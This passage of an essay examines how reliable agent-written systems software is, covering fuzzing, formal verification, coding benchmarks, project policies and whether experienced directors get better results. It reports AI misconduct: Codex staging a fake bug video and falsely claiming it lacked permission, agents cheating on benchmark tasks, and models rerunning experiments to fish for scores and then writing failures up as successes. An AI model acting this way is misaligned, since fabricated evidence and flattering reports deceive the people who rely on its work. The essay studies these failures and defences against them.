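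Fuzzing could find the deadlock within seconds or only after months, depending on how the test is designed. If two threads move files between A and B in opposite directions, 1,000 times a second each, they will deadlock after about ten seconds on average. If each thread instead picks its folders at random from 1,000, the two will rarely pick the same pair in reverse, and a deadlock will take about four months on average. Luu found that models make this kind of design decision badly without direction.

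A fuzzer also has to recognise a failure when it happens. It can easily detect a crash or a freeze, but it may miss a failure such as the function moving a file without preserving its owner. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) explains that such logic bugs, which break an implicit rule about how the software should work, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest methods worked best. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues had an agent infer the rules from the code and test them on generated inputs. The agent found bugs in widely used packages such as NumPy and Pandas, so an expert doesn't always have to write the rules, though people validated the findings extensively before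 reporting them.

Using a trusted file system as an oracle would expose the forgotten owner, because the trusted system would keep the owner. It wouldn't make the deadlock any more likely to occur during a test. Concurrency also complicates comparing the two systems, since the same operations can have more than one correct result. If two programs move different files to the same name at once, either file may end up with that name.

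Compiler engineers have a stronger form of comparison, called translation validation. A tool analyses a piece of code before and after optimisation and looks for any input on which the two versions differ, rather than trying sample inputs. Zheng and colleagues gave their agents LLVM's validator, among other tools. In one of their bugs, the optimiser had wrongly dropped an operation that removes a number's sign, and the validator produced a negative number for which the optimised program gave the wrong answer. The team left out random testing because it seldom finds LLVM's bugs within a few hours, but random programs had quickly revealed miscompilations in Carlini's compiler. Random testing works best on immature code, which agents often produce in large amounts.

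An exhaustive checker controls which thread runs next and tries every order, so finding a timing fault doesn't depend on chance. For one move in each direction, the locks allow only six orders. Four finish and two deadlock, so six short runs are certain to find the fault. The number of orders grows extremely fast, though. Two threads that take 20 steps each and never wait for one another can run in about 138 billion orders. Checkers skip orders that can't make a difference, but someone still has to choose a small scenario, and a scenario with two programs will not reveal a deadlock that needs three.

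Another method, which takes less work, is to use a tool that records the order in which the code takes its locks. The tool warns if the code ever takes lock A before lock B and also B before A, even in tests that run one after another. Linux includes such a tool. Its builder had to understand deadlocks, but a programmer can run it without the same understanding.

### Passing the check without doing the work

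An agent that runs its own checks can also falsely report success. Before Codex staged the video of a bug for Luu, it blamed a change from outside the period he had asked about, then one or two others that obviously weren't responsible. When he asked for a video from the normal test environment, it falsely claimed that it lacked permission and offered one from a different browser tool. Luu says he wasn't really qualified even to write a test for this part of the product. He caught the fake because something felt wrong and he repeated the steps by hand, which took suspicion and a little patience more than expertise.

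Nearly everything Luu has since tried against false bug reports has helped. Having independent agents repeatedly check an alleged bug cuts false reports substantially. Giving the agents different roles, including one whose job is to disagree, worked better for the same money than asking the same question several times. Requiring a video or similar record helps a little even before anyone looks at it. It helps more if one agent reviews the video and another reviews the test code that produced it, where Codex's artificial browser would have been visible.

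These measures may matter as much as the model. Luu recounts that another developer, Dennis Snell, spent a day sorting through security reports, many of them worthless, that Anthropic had generated with its Mythos model and forwarded to Snell's employer. Luu, using a model he thinks was somewhat weaker, was steadily finding bugs with no known false reports. This is a single comparison based on two people's recollections, and some of Luu's reports may have been false without anyone noticing.

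Luu's most dependable check on the code is support tickets from customers. At his company, agents propose fixes for the reported bugs and try to add tests that would have found them, and people review all the fixes. For a kernel, though, a customer may have already lost data by the time they file a ticket.

A check can also lose its meaning without any deception. Luu directed agents in building a program that plays the board game Azul, and found it easy to make changes that let it beat every earlier version. Its measured rating could rise by 1,000 or 2,000 points without the program playing any better against people or programs with a different style.

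Luu also warns against repairing only the visible symptom of a fault. At one stage his program nearly always opened in the same column. He sometimes rearranged the columns halfway through a practice game, rather than making the program value that column less. The program learned to use all the columns, and its play became more robust in general. In the folder example, an agent could stop the freeze by making the function give up if it waits more than a second for a lock. The stress test would then finish, but moves would occasionally fail for no reason a user could see, and the locks would still be in the wrong order.

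Some agents now notice that they are being tested. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports signs of this in 49% of Fable 5's runs, compared with 16.7% of Opus 4.8's and 2% of GPT-5.5's. Agents that showed these signs often also searched for an existing solution. In one run, Opus 4.8 concluded that someone had introduced the bug on purpose, and compared the code with an earlier version to find it. This would be good debugging on a real project, but it inflates a benchmark score, so the organisers restricted internet access and removed 12 of the 100 tasks because an agent had successfully cheated on them.

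### Code that works and code that maintainers want

That benchmark, Senior SWE-Bench, gives two scores. A "basic" solve means that the program passes tests of its behaviour. A "tasteful" solve also depends on whether the code avoids bloat, follows the project's practices and respects the design preferences written into each task. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) describes the grading used since late July. Each agent attempts every task three times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judge the quality of the code, and the benchmark averages their scores. The organisers had earlier checked that the AI judges agreed with human experts.

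Claude Opus 5 had the best basic score, 62.1%, but its tasteful score was 34.7%. Out of 95 tasks, 59 of its solutions worked and 33 of those were also good, so more than two in five of its working solutions failed on quality. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had the same tasteful score. In October, Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* still listed 34.7% as the highest tasteful score, which Fable 5.1 had also reached by then.

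The three models that tied in July did well on different tasks. All three produced a tasteful solution on only 13 tasks, while at least one did so on 55. A team that ran all three and always recognised the best result would succeed on 58% of the tasks instead of 35%. Picking the best result takes less work than writing the code or directing every step, but a person or model still has to be able to tell which version is good.

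It is uncertain whether models can do this reliably. GPT-5.5's tasteful score rose from 15.9% in early July to 29.5% at the end of the month. The set of tasks changed in that time, and the effort settings may have too. A panel of judges also replaced the single judge, but the panel was slightly stricter, so it can't explain the rise. Because the score can nearly double for one model within a month, it is more useful for comparing models on the same day than for deciding whether to merge a particular piece of code.

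Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, relies more on the people who run software projects. Its research head, Silas Alberti, says in Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) that the company built its FrontierCode benchmark because other tests kept rewarding code that wouldn't survive in a real codebase. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing FrontierCode* that maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each task. The maintainers also listed the faults that would make them refuse a change, and a solution with any of these faults scores zero. The requests are about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, so the agent has to infer much of what the maintainer wants.

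In June, the best model, Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version in October. Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on it, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and the next model, Grok 4.7, 28.6%. Only solutions without a disqualifying fault earn credit, and that credit can be partial, so Opus 5.5 must have avoided such faults in at least 45.5% of its attempts, and probably more.

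The new version puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that nobody states but that an agent can infer from the request and the code. One such requirement is to fix a bug everywhere it occurs. If an agent corrects the lock order in the function that moves files but leaves the same mistake in the function that swaps two files, it has done what it was asked, but the system is still broken. Cognition says people still have to intervene because models struggle with unstated constraints. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

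Expert review improves code, but human reviewers miss flaws too. In 80% of the new tasks, the benchmark's reference solution differs from the change the project accepted, and Cognition reports that its audits often found subtle flaws in the accepted versions. In one case, an AI agent found a security hole that the maintainers had let through.

Few of the tasks that either benchmark describes involve systems software. One of Ehrenberg's examples is from Immich, a program for storing photographs. The nearest equivalent for systems software is still the LLVM developers' review of AI-written patches that had passed the tests. For bugs that required changes to several files, they accepted only one fix from any of the models.

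### Proofs for 123 libraries

Testing covers only the inputs that the tests use. A four-byte input has about 4.3 billion possible values, and many programs accept megabytes. Formal verification covers all inputs at once by reasoning about the code, just as you can prove that the sum of two even numbers is even without trying particular numbers.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, published with the company Theorem in October 2026, is the strongest evidence so far that agents can formally verify software. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such verification used to take years of expert effort. The proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years.

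The project avoided much of the usual difficulty of deciding what to prove because the libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed arbitrary data to a library and fail if something goes wrong. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, reports that the team converted these tests automatically into formal specifications. Claude then had to prove that the program would not fail on any input of up to 64 MB. A program of 18,000 processor instructions needed a proof of about 600,000 lines, and the proofs came to about 180 million lines in all.

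Nobody has to read those lines, because a small program called a proof checker verifies every step. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that this makes proofs an ideal job for language models. If a model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the agent tries again. Kleppmann would prefer AI-generated code with such a proof to handcrafted code.

The work also turned up hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and Claude prepared fixes for them. One bug was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. All the libraries had already undergone a good deal of automatic testing through OSS-Fuzz, Google's testing programme for open-source software.

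Another advantage of proofs about compiled code is that they don't depend on the compiler being correct. If an agent-written compiler turned a sound program into a faulty one, any attempt to prove the compiled version safe would fail. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a similar proof for x86, the more complicated type of processor found in most PCs and servers. Human experts guided leading models in that project.

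However, the comparison with seL4 makes the new proofs look stronger than they are. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) points out that seL4's proof shows that its 8,700 lines of C do exactly what their specification requires, for every input. A proof that code never crashes shows much less. If Ana's unpacker silently lost half of a damaged archive, a proof that it never crashed would still be correct. The Anthropic project went further in one case and proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format conforms to the published standard.

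### Choosing and reading the statement

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the limits of the main result. The proofs apply only to 239 entry points into the libraries, to inputs under 64 MB, and to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They also cover only single-threaded programs, so they could not have dealt with the two folders.

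A proof about threads would reveal the deadlock only if the statement being proved ruled deadlocks out. The faulty function satisfies the statement "whenever the function returns, the file is in the target folder and no longer in the source", because a deadlocked call never returns. The statement must also require that every call eventually returns. An expert in concurrency would add this requirement by habit, while a novice might think the shorter statement is complete.

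Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells formal verification, list similar choices for a queue that several threads share. The choices are whether the proof has to show that items come out in the order they went in or only that the queue never damages memory, whether the system can run out of memory, and which operations happen in a single step that no other thread can interrupt. A correct proof of the wrong property is useless, so all of these have to be settled before a proof means anything.

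Models often get this part wrong. In one example that Tolmach and Klaus give, researchers gave a model a deliberately false claim, that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (it is actually 45). When the model translated this for a proof checker, it specified that x was a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, so any conclusion follows from that condition. The false claim became provable, and the checker would have accepted the proof. An agent told to complete a proof could weaken its statement in the same way instead of fixing the bug.

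The model can also describe a program other than the one being checked. When researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how the etcd database keeps its copies in agreement, it produced something very close to the description in the original research paper on that method. Claude's description passed every check but had little to do with etcd's own code. Across the leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the program. Proofs about compiled code largely avoid this problem because they start from the instructions the processor will run.

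Even a good proof may not cover everything a program depends on. kirancodes had Claude attack a compression library that its developers had verified in Lean, a language with a built-in proof checker. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and tried nearly 106 million inputs. It found no memory errors in the library's own code, a remarkable result for any program that handles compressed files. But it did find one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run. jmason (2026), in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, quotes the conclusion that this bug and the other one from the experiment both lay outside what the proofs covered.

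In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified". Keles trusts a bug report more readily than a claim of verification because any programmer can run the failing input, whereas judging a proof requires examining its definitions, its model of the machine and the proof checker. seL4 earned its reputation because specialists reviewed it and built on it for years, and nobody can give that attention to everything agents now prove.

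Proof greatly reduces how much an expert has to read. The statement about moving files takes two sentences, while the code might take hundreds of lines. Almost any programmer can check that "this program never crashes" is the right statement to prove, but for a scheduler or a file system, the few lines an expert still has to read are the hardest part of the job.

### What LLVM and Linux ask of contributors

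The LLVM compiler project and the Linux kernel both accept AI-written code, but both require a person to take responsibility for it. LLVM contributors must read the code before submitting it and be able to answer questions about it. They count as the author, however much of the code an agent wrote. Agents may not post or act in the project's forums without a person's approval. Contributors also may not use AI on the simple tasks that LLVM sets aside for beginners, because those tasks exist to teach people.

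Under the Linux kernel's guidance, adopted around the start of 2026, an AI agent may not add the "Signed-off-by" line that every change needs. A contributor uses that line to certify, under the Developer Certificate of Origin, that they have the right to submit the code, and only a person can make that legal statement. The person who signs must review everything the AI generated, check that it complies with the kernel's licence, and take full responsibility for it. A separate "Assisted-by" line names the model and tools. Individual maintainers may ask for extra testing or reject the change.

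Both projects cite reviewers' limited time as well as the legal reason. Under LLVM's policy, a contribution should be worth more to the project than the time it takes to review. Better checks would weaken the argument about time, since a reviewer could spend less time on a change that came with a convincing proof. They wouldn't weaken the legal argument, because a proof can't show where code came from.

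Neither project requires the responsible person to be an expert. A beginner could read every line of the function that moves files, find nothing wrong, and sign it in good faith. The deadlock would then reach users unless a tool caught it or a reviewer thought to ask which folder the function locks first.

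## Whether an experienced director gets better results

Experienced engineers directed the main projects described above, so those projects can't show what the experience added. Most studies of developers don't settle this either, because they usually compare people with and without AI rather than experienced and inexperienced people using it.

### Two trials that measured speed

The best-known trial is METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and the researchers randomly assigned each one to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers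 used the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers had years of experience with their codebases, but tasks took them 19% longer when they could use AI. They had predicted that AI would save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. They were fairly good at judging which tasks would take longest, but their experience did very little to help them judge whether AI was speeding them up.

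There were signs that AI slowed developers down most on the tasks they knew best. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and told the researchers that it didn't use unwritten knowledge about the project.

Experience can still be an advantage even when AI slows experts down. Suppose an expert would take 60 minutes to fix a bug alone and 71 with AI, while a newcomer would take six hours alone and three with AI. With AI, the expert still finishes in less than half the newcomer's time. The trial measured how AI affected experienced people's work, but the dispute is about how much experience contributes to the results people get with AI.

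It also measured time, not reliability, but the two are connected. The projects' strict reviewers held all code to the same standard, so developers had to fix poor AI code before it could be accepted. Developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output, so some of the slowdown came from maintaining code quality.

Those models are long out of date. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial. It began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks by 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The original developers now took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones took 4% less. Both estimates are so uncertain that the true effect could be a 9% slowdown. METR thinks the true saving is probably larger than it measured, because 30% to 50% of the developers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that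 would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

People's own estimates are higher, but the first trial makes them hard to trust. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they remembered how wrong developers in the first trial had been.

### What experienced developers do differently

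*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) found that experienced developers generally enjoy using agents but keep control by planning and supervising the work and refusing to let the agents decide the design. Suggested reasons include their responsibility to real users and their concern for engineering principles that are hard to instil in an agent. Other suggested reasons are that they know things about their codebases that the agent doesn't, so delegating leads to frustrating rounds of correction, and that problems can take a long time to fix when an agent fails in a field they don't know.

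This is good evidence of what professionals believe works. It doesn't show that their software is more reliable than it would be if they intervened less, and the developers in METR's first trial were wrong about a simpler question, whether AI had sped up their work.

In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) examined 9,427 agent-written pull requests dated up to August 2025, comparing 390 "core" developers, who wrote and reviewed the largest share of their project's changes, with 1,311 "peripheral" ones. Core developers more consistently required the project's automatic checks to pass, while peripheral developers were more likely to merge an agent's work without running them. Both groups merged about three-quarters of the pull requests unmodified.

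Skipping the checks is risky, but preventing it takes little expertise. A project can configure its repository to refuse any change that hasn't passed them, which protects beginners and veterans equally. The data also don't show how many of the merged changes later proved faulty. "Core" describes someone's position in a project more than their skill, so a kernel engineer with 30 years' experience who has just joined a project would count as peripheral.

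Developers who know their subject but are new to agents may not get good results from them straight away. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) reports on two days on which developers at an industrial company tried an agent on their own kind of work. The agent matched or beat unaided work on both days for only one task, generating trajectory matrices, which involves a lot of monotonous typing. The study calls the developers' inexperience with agents a major factor. On the first day, 2 of 10 solutions made with the agent followed all the company's programming standards, and on the second, 5 of 8 did, but the agent's disadvantage in producing working programs mostly remained.

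### Experts and novices with the same agent

*From Prompting to Verification* (2026) points out that most findings about experience come from separate studies of professionals and of students, and that few studies compare the two groups directly. *(Im)Paired Programming* comes closest to a direct comparison. Its 54 computer science students took a quiz on web programming, then built a web version of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. Some used an agent that edited their code, and others used a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples.

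With the chatbot, students who had done better on the quiz produced more accurate programs, but with the agent, the quiz score made no difference because nearly everyone's program was good. The stronger students did understand their code better. However, when all the students later had to extend their programs without the agent, the agent users' quiz scores no longer predicted how well they did.

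The task was too easy to show that agents make experience unnecessary. GPT-4.1, an old model by now, could produce most of the game on request, so there was little for a skilled director to improve. The participants were also all students, with about five years of coding experience on average. The result probably holds for small, familiar programs whose faults are visible on the screen. It is less likely to hold for a deadlock that appears once every four months, because a novice would have no reason to look for it.

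No published study appears to have compared experts and novices directing the same agent on a compiler, a kernel or other hard systems software. This is the largest gap in the evidence on the whole question.

Cost is probably one reason. If 20 kernel engineers and 20 web developers each spent 40 hours directing an agent to build a file system, wages alone would come to $240,000 at the $150 an hour that METR paid in its first trial. If 30% of the kernel engineers' file systems and 60% of the web developers' contained a serious fault, a trial of that size would have only about an even chance of detecting the difference. The model would also be out of date by the time anyone published the result.

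### When a model directs the work

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared people with models as directors of the same coding agent. In each of eight AI research tasks, the director had 40 hours of computing on one powerful chip to get the best possible result, for example by improving the data used to train a language model. The director described an experiment in words, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. Nobody told Opus 4.8 whether its director was a person or a model.

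The human directors were 24 researchers with experience of the relevant problem, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They could not use AI to plan experiments or interpret the results. At least two attempted each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn used only the best attempt as the standard. They measured how much computing a model needed to reach the same score. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient, so it would need about 17 hours to get as far as the best expert did in 40. The plausible range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times. The model's runs cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for a person's.

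The director still mattered even with a capable coding agent, although the best director was no longer a person. When o1, a model from 2024, directed the same agent, the best expert matched its final score with only about 7% of the computing. Poor direction therefore wasted most of o1's computing budget. Models like o1 typically found one workable approach and then only adjusted its settings.

The experts were still better at judging whether a result was real or due to chance. The strongest of them first measured how much the score varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real.

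Models also did worse without a clear measure of success. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four of the tasks, so the director had to work out what to aim for. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert's to 0.54 times. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The 0.54 figure also understates the model's relative efficiency, because the scoring method was not hidden from the experts. Jaffe and Sherburn did not try this with Opus 5.5.

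Epoch AI set a harder problem in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). It gave two models 3,000 hours of computing each to invent a new way to train language models, then compared their results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. After allowing for the extra time its method took, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at most 15% of the human method's improvement, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

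Both models nevertheless wrote up their work as if it had succeeded. When they got stuck, they repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best score. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but barely mentioned it in its write-up. If a useless method's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the true value, which can easily be mistaken for a real improvement.

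Newer models did better but still didn't match the human method, which they had probably seen in training. TasteVal also found no fundamentally new idea in the 540 final submissions it classified. But none of the experts' final submissions contained one either, so invention didn't separate the experts from the models there.

### How far research resembles systems work

Directing experiments is similar to directing the construction of a compiler. In both, someone has to choose what to try next, predict the result and notice when the prediction is wrong. Biggar found the fault in his compiler's use of registers because he expected an improvement that didn't happen. TasteVal tested prediction on its own by asking models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models closed about half the gap in accuracy between repeating the previous score and the best prediction that chance variation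 would allow.

Repeating a run until it looks good would also do damage in systems work. If a kernel test deadlocks in two runs out of three, an agent that runs it up to five times will see at least one pass about 87% of the time. Someone who understands concurrency would treat the deadlocks as the real finding and give the pass almost no weight, but an agent trying to finish the task may report the pass.

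But the differences matter more for reliability. TasteVal's tasks have a score that can always go a little higher, so a director who misses one good idea can make up for it with another, whereas a kernel with one missing lock is broken even if its scheduler is excellent. Scoring in TasteVal usually takes under ten minutes, while a design mistake in a file system may take years to appear. The tasks also come with their goals already chosen, and nobody has to maintain the result. I think TasteVal is therefore most informative about jobs such as making a compiler's output faster, and least informative about deciding what a file system must guarantee after a power failure.

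Others have questioned how far such tests carry over even within research. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that agents make progress where success is easy to verify, but that in much of research it isn't. Models similarly fell short on ordinary office work when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six of them in November on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

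### Agents that supervise other agents

Factory, a company that sells coding agents, tested whether models can supervise software development. *What it Takes for Coding Agents to Complete Large Software Tasks* (Luan, 2026) reports on 24 of the hardest ProgramBench tasks. In one condition, a single agent rebuilt the program and decided when it had finished. In the other, three agents running on the same model had separate roles.

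Before any coding, a validator explored the original program and wrote hundreds of test cases for the new one. An implementer then wrote the program without seeing those cases. The validator ran them and grouped the failures by cause, and an orchestrator turned the findings into general instructions, such as one covering "all 11 grid methods" of a command. Because the implementer learned only which features were weak, it couldn't write code that handled just the test inputs. The orchestrator also decided when to stop.

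The results come from ProgramBench's hidden tests:

| Model | Median share of tests passed, single agent | Median share, three roles | Typical running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 56.7% | 89.3% | 8.5 hours, then 96 |
| Kimi K3 | 45.1% | 75.4% | 9 hours, then 64 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.6% | 66.2% | 1.5 hours, then 24 |

The clearest example is gdal, a tool for processing maps and satellite images. A single Fable 5 agent wrote 17,000 lines, passed 36% of the tests and judged the work complete. With three roles, the same model wrote 115,000 lines and passed 90%. Yang and colleagues found that agents in ProgramBench nearly always stopped on their own, and Factory's single agents did too. The single agents could evidently have written much more of the program but failed to detect how much was missing.

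This supports the earlier suggestion that an agent could do most of what Ana did in her four days. The validator collected the cases and compared the outputs. It could add cases as it learned more about the original program, but it could not relax the standard to suit the new program. For gdal, it allowed only two exceptions to an exact match, a memory address and a date. It could not have decided, as Ana did, that the original program was wrong about twelve damaged archives.

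Factory is building this arrangement into its product, so it has an interest in the result. It chose the tasks by hand and ran each combination once. In the Fable 5 comparison, six tasks used Opus because safety filters had blocked Fable. The three-role version of gdal cost 14 times as much. Luan replies that the single agents had stopped on their own, so a bigger budget wouldn't have helped them. But Carlini's short script solved that problem by restarting his agents whenever they stopped. Restarting a single agent until it had spent the same amount would show whether the separate roles mattered or only the extra work did.

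The method's results also depended on the model. With GPT-5.6 Sol, three of the rebuilt programs were worse than the single agent's, and one, a log viewer called lnav, fell from 43% to 21%. No program passed every test under either arrangement. The closest, a small text-filtering tool, passed 1,210 of 1,215.

People at Factory designed the roles and decided what each agent could see, which took experienced judgement. But they did this only once, then used the same design for all 24 programs without intervening. If that works more widely, a few skilled engineers could supply the judgement for many projects, and the person who starts each run might need much less of it.

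### Whether people will still gain the experience

Even if experienced directors do get better results, today's directors learned by doing work that agents now do. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial that Anthropic ran on how AI affects that learning. In the trial, 52 engineers had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Trio manages several activities at once, a simpler problem related to concurrency in kernels. One of the programs had to print a message every second while other functions ran. Half the engineers could ask an AI assistant for help, including the complete answer.

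All of them then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic reports that the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the group without it averaged 67%, and that the largest difference was on questions about finding faults. The assistant saved only about two minutes, a difference that could have been due to chance. Shen and Tamkin suspect that the engineers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to resolve them.

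How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Four engineers who had the assistant write all the code finished fastest and averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves took under three minutes longer and averaged 65%. Two who had the assistant write the code and then asked it questions until they understood averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and because the engineers chose their own methods, the more curious ones might have scored well anyway. *(Im)Paired Programming* similarly found that students who pasted in the task and accepted every edit understood their code least.

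The trial used GPT-4o in a chat window, and participants took the quiz straight after the task. More than half of them had been programming for at least seven years, so the trial doesn't show that AI harms only beginners. It measured whether people learned one new library, so it isn't direct evidence of whether experts forget old skills. Fan (2026) argues in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that existing data can't show whether AI is eroding skills across the population, because companies record how people use AI but not what they can do without it.

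People who keep large online services running also describe losing knowledge of a particular system, which happens faster than losing skill. Great Circle (2026) argues that engineers lose this current knowledge first and their skill later. Engineers who were troubleshooting a service last week will notice when it behaves oddly today, but they won't if an agent did that work for them. Sylvain Kalache writes in Maestro's *AI Fails Like We Do* (2026) that when a program fails, engineers traditionally look up who wrote the faulty part and ask them to help. The records still give a name, but that person may only have prompted an AI and may not know the code.

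The failures that agents leave to engineers are also the hardest. A discussion reported by InfoQ (2026) calls this the "Leftover Principle", which closely follows Bainbridge's argument about operators who stop practising. If an engineer used to deal with 60 failures a year and agents now resolve 54 of them, she would need ten years to see as many as she once saw in one, and all of them would be failures the agents could not resolve.

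One reply is that programmers have already lost a similar skill without much harm. A speaker at another InfoQ event pointed out that compilers are automation too, and that hardly anyone writes assembly language now. The comparison is reassuring for most software, because most programmers can trust their compiler without reading its output, but less so for compilers and kernels, whose developers still need to know assembly. The speaker also wanted junior engineers to keep learning the skills needed to supervise automation.

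Another reply is that models will soon supply the judgement as well, so nobody will need to learn it. TasteVal gives this some support, since the efficiency of the best models there has doubled about every three months since December 2025. But the quality of their final results, however much computing they used, has doubled only about every 15 months. An engineer who starts learning about kernels today might need ten years to become an expert, so companies have to decide whether to train people long before they know whether they will need the experts.
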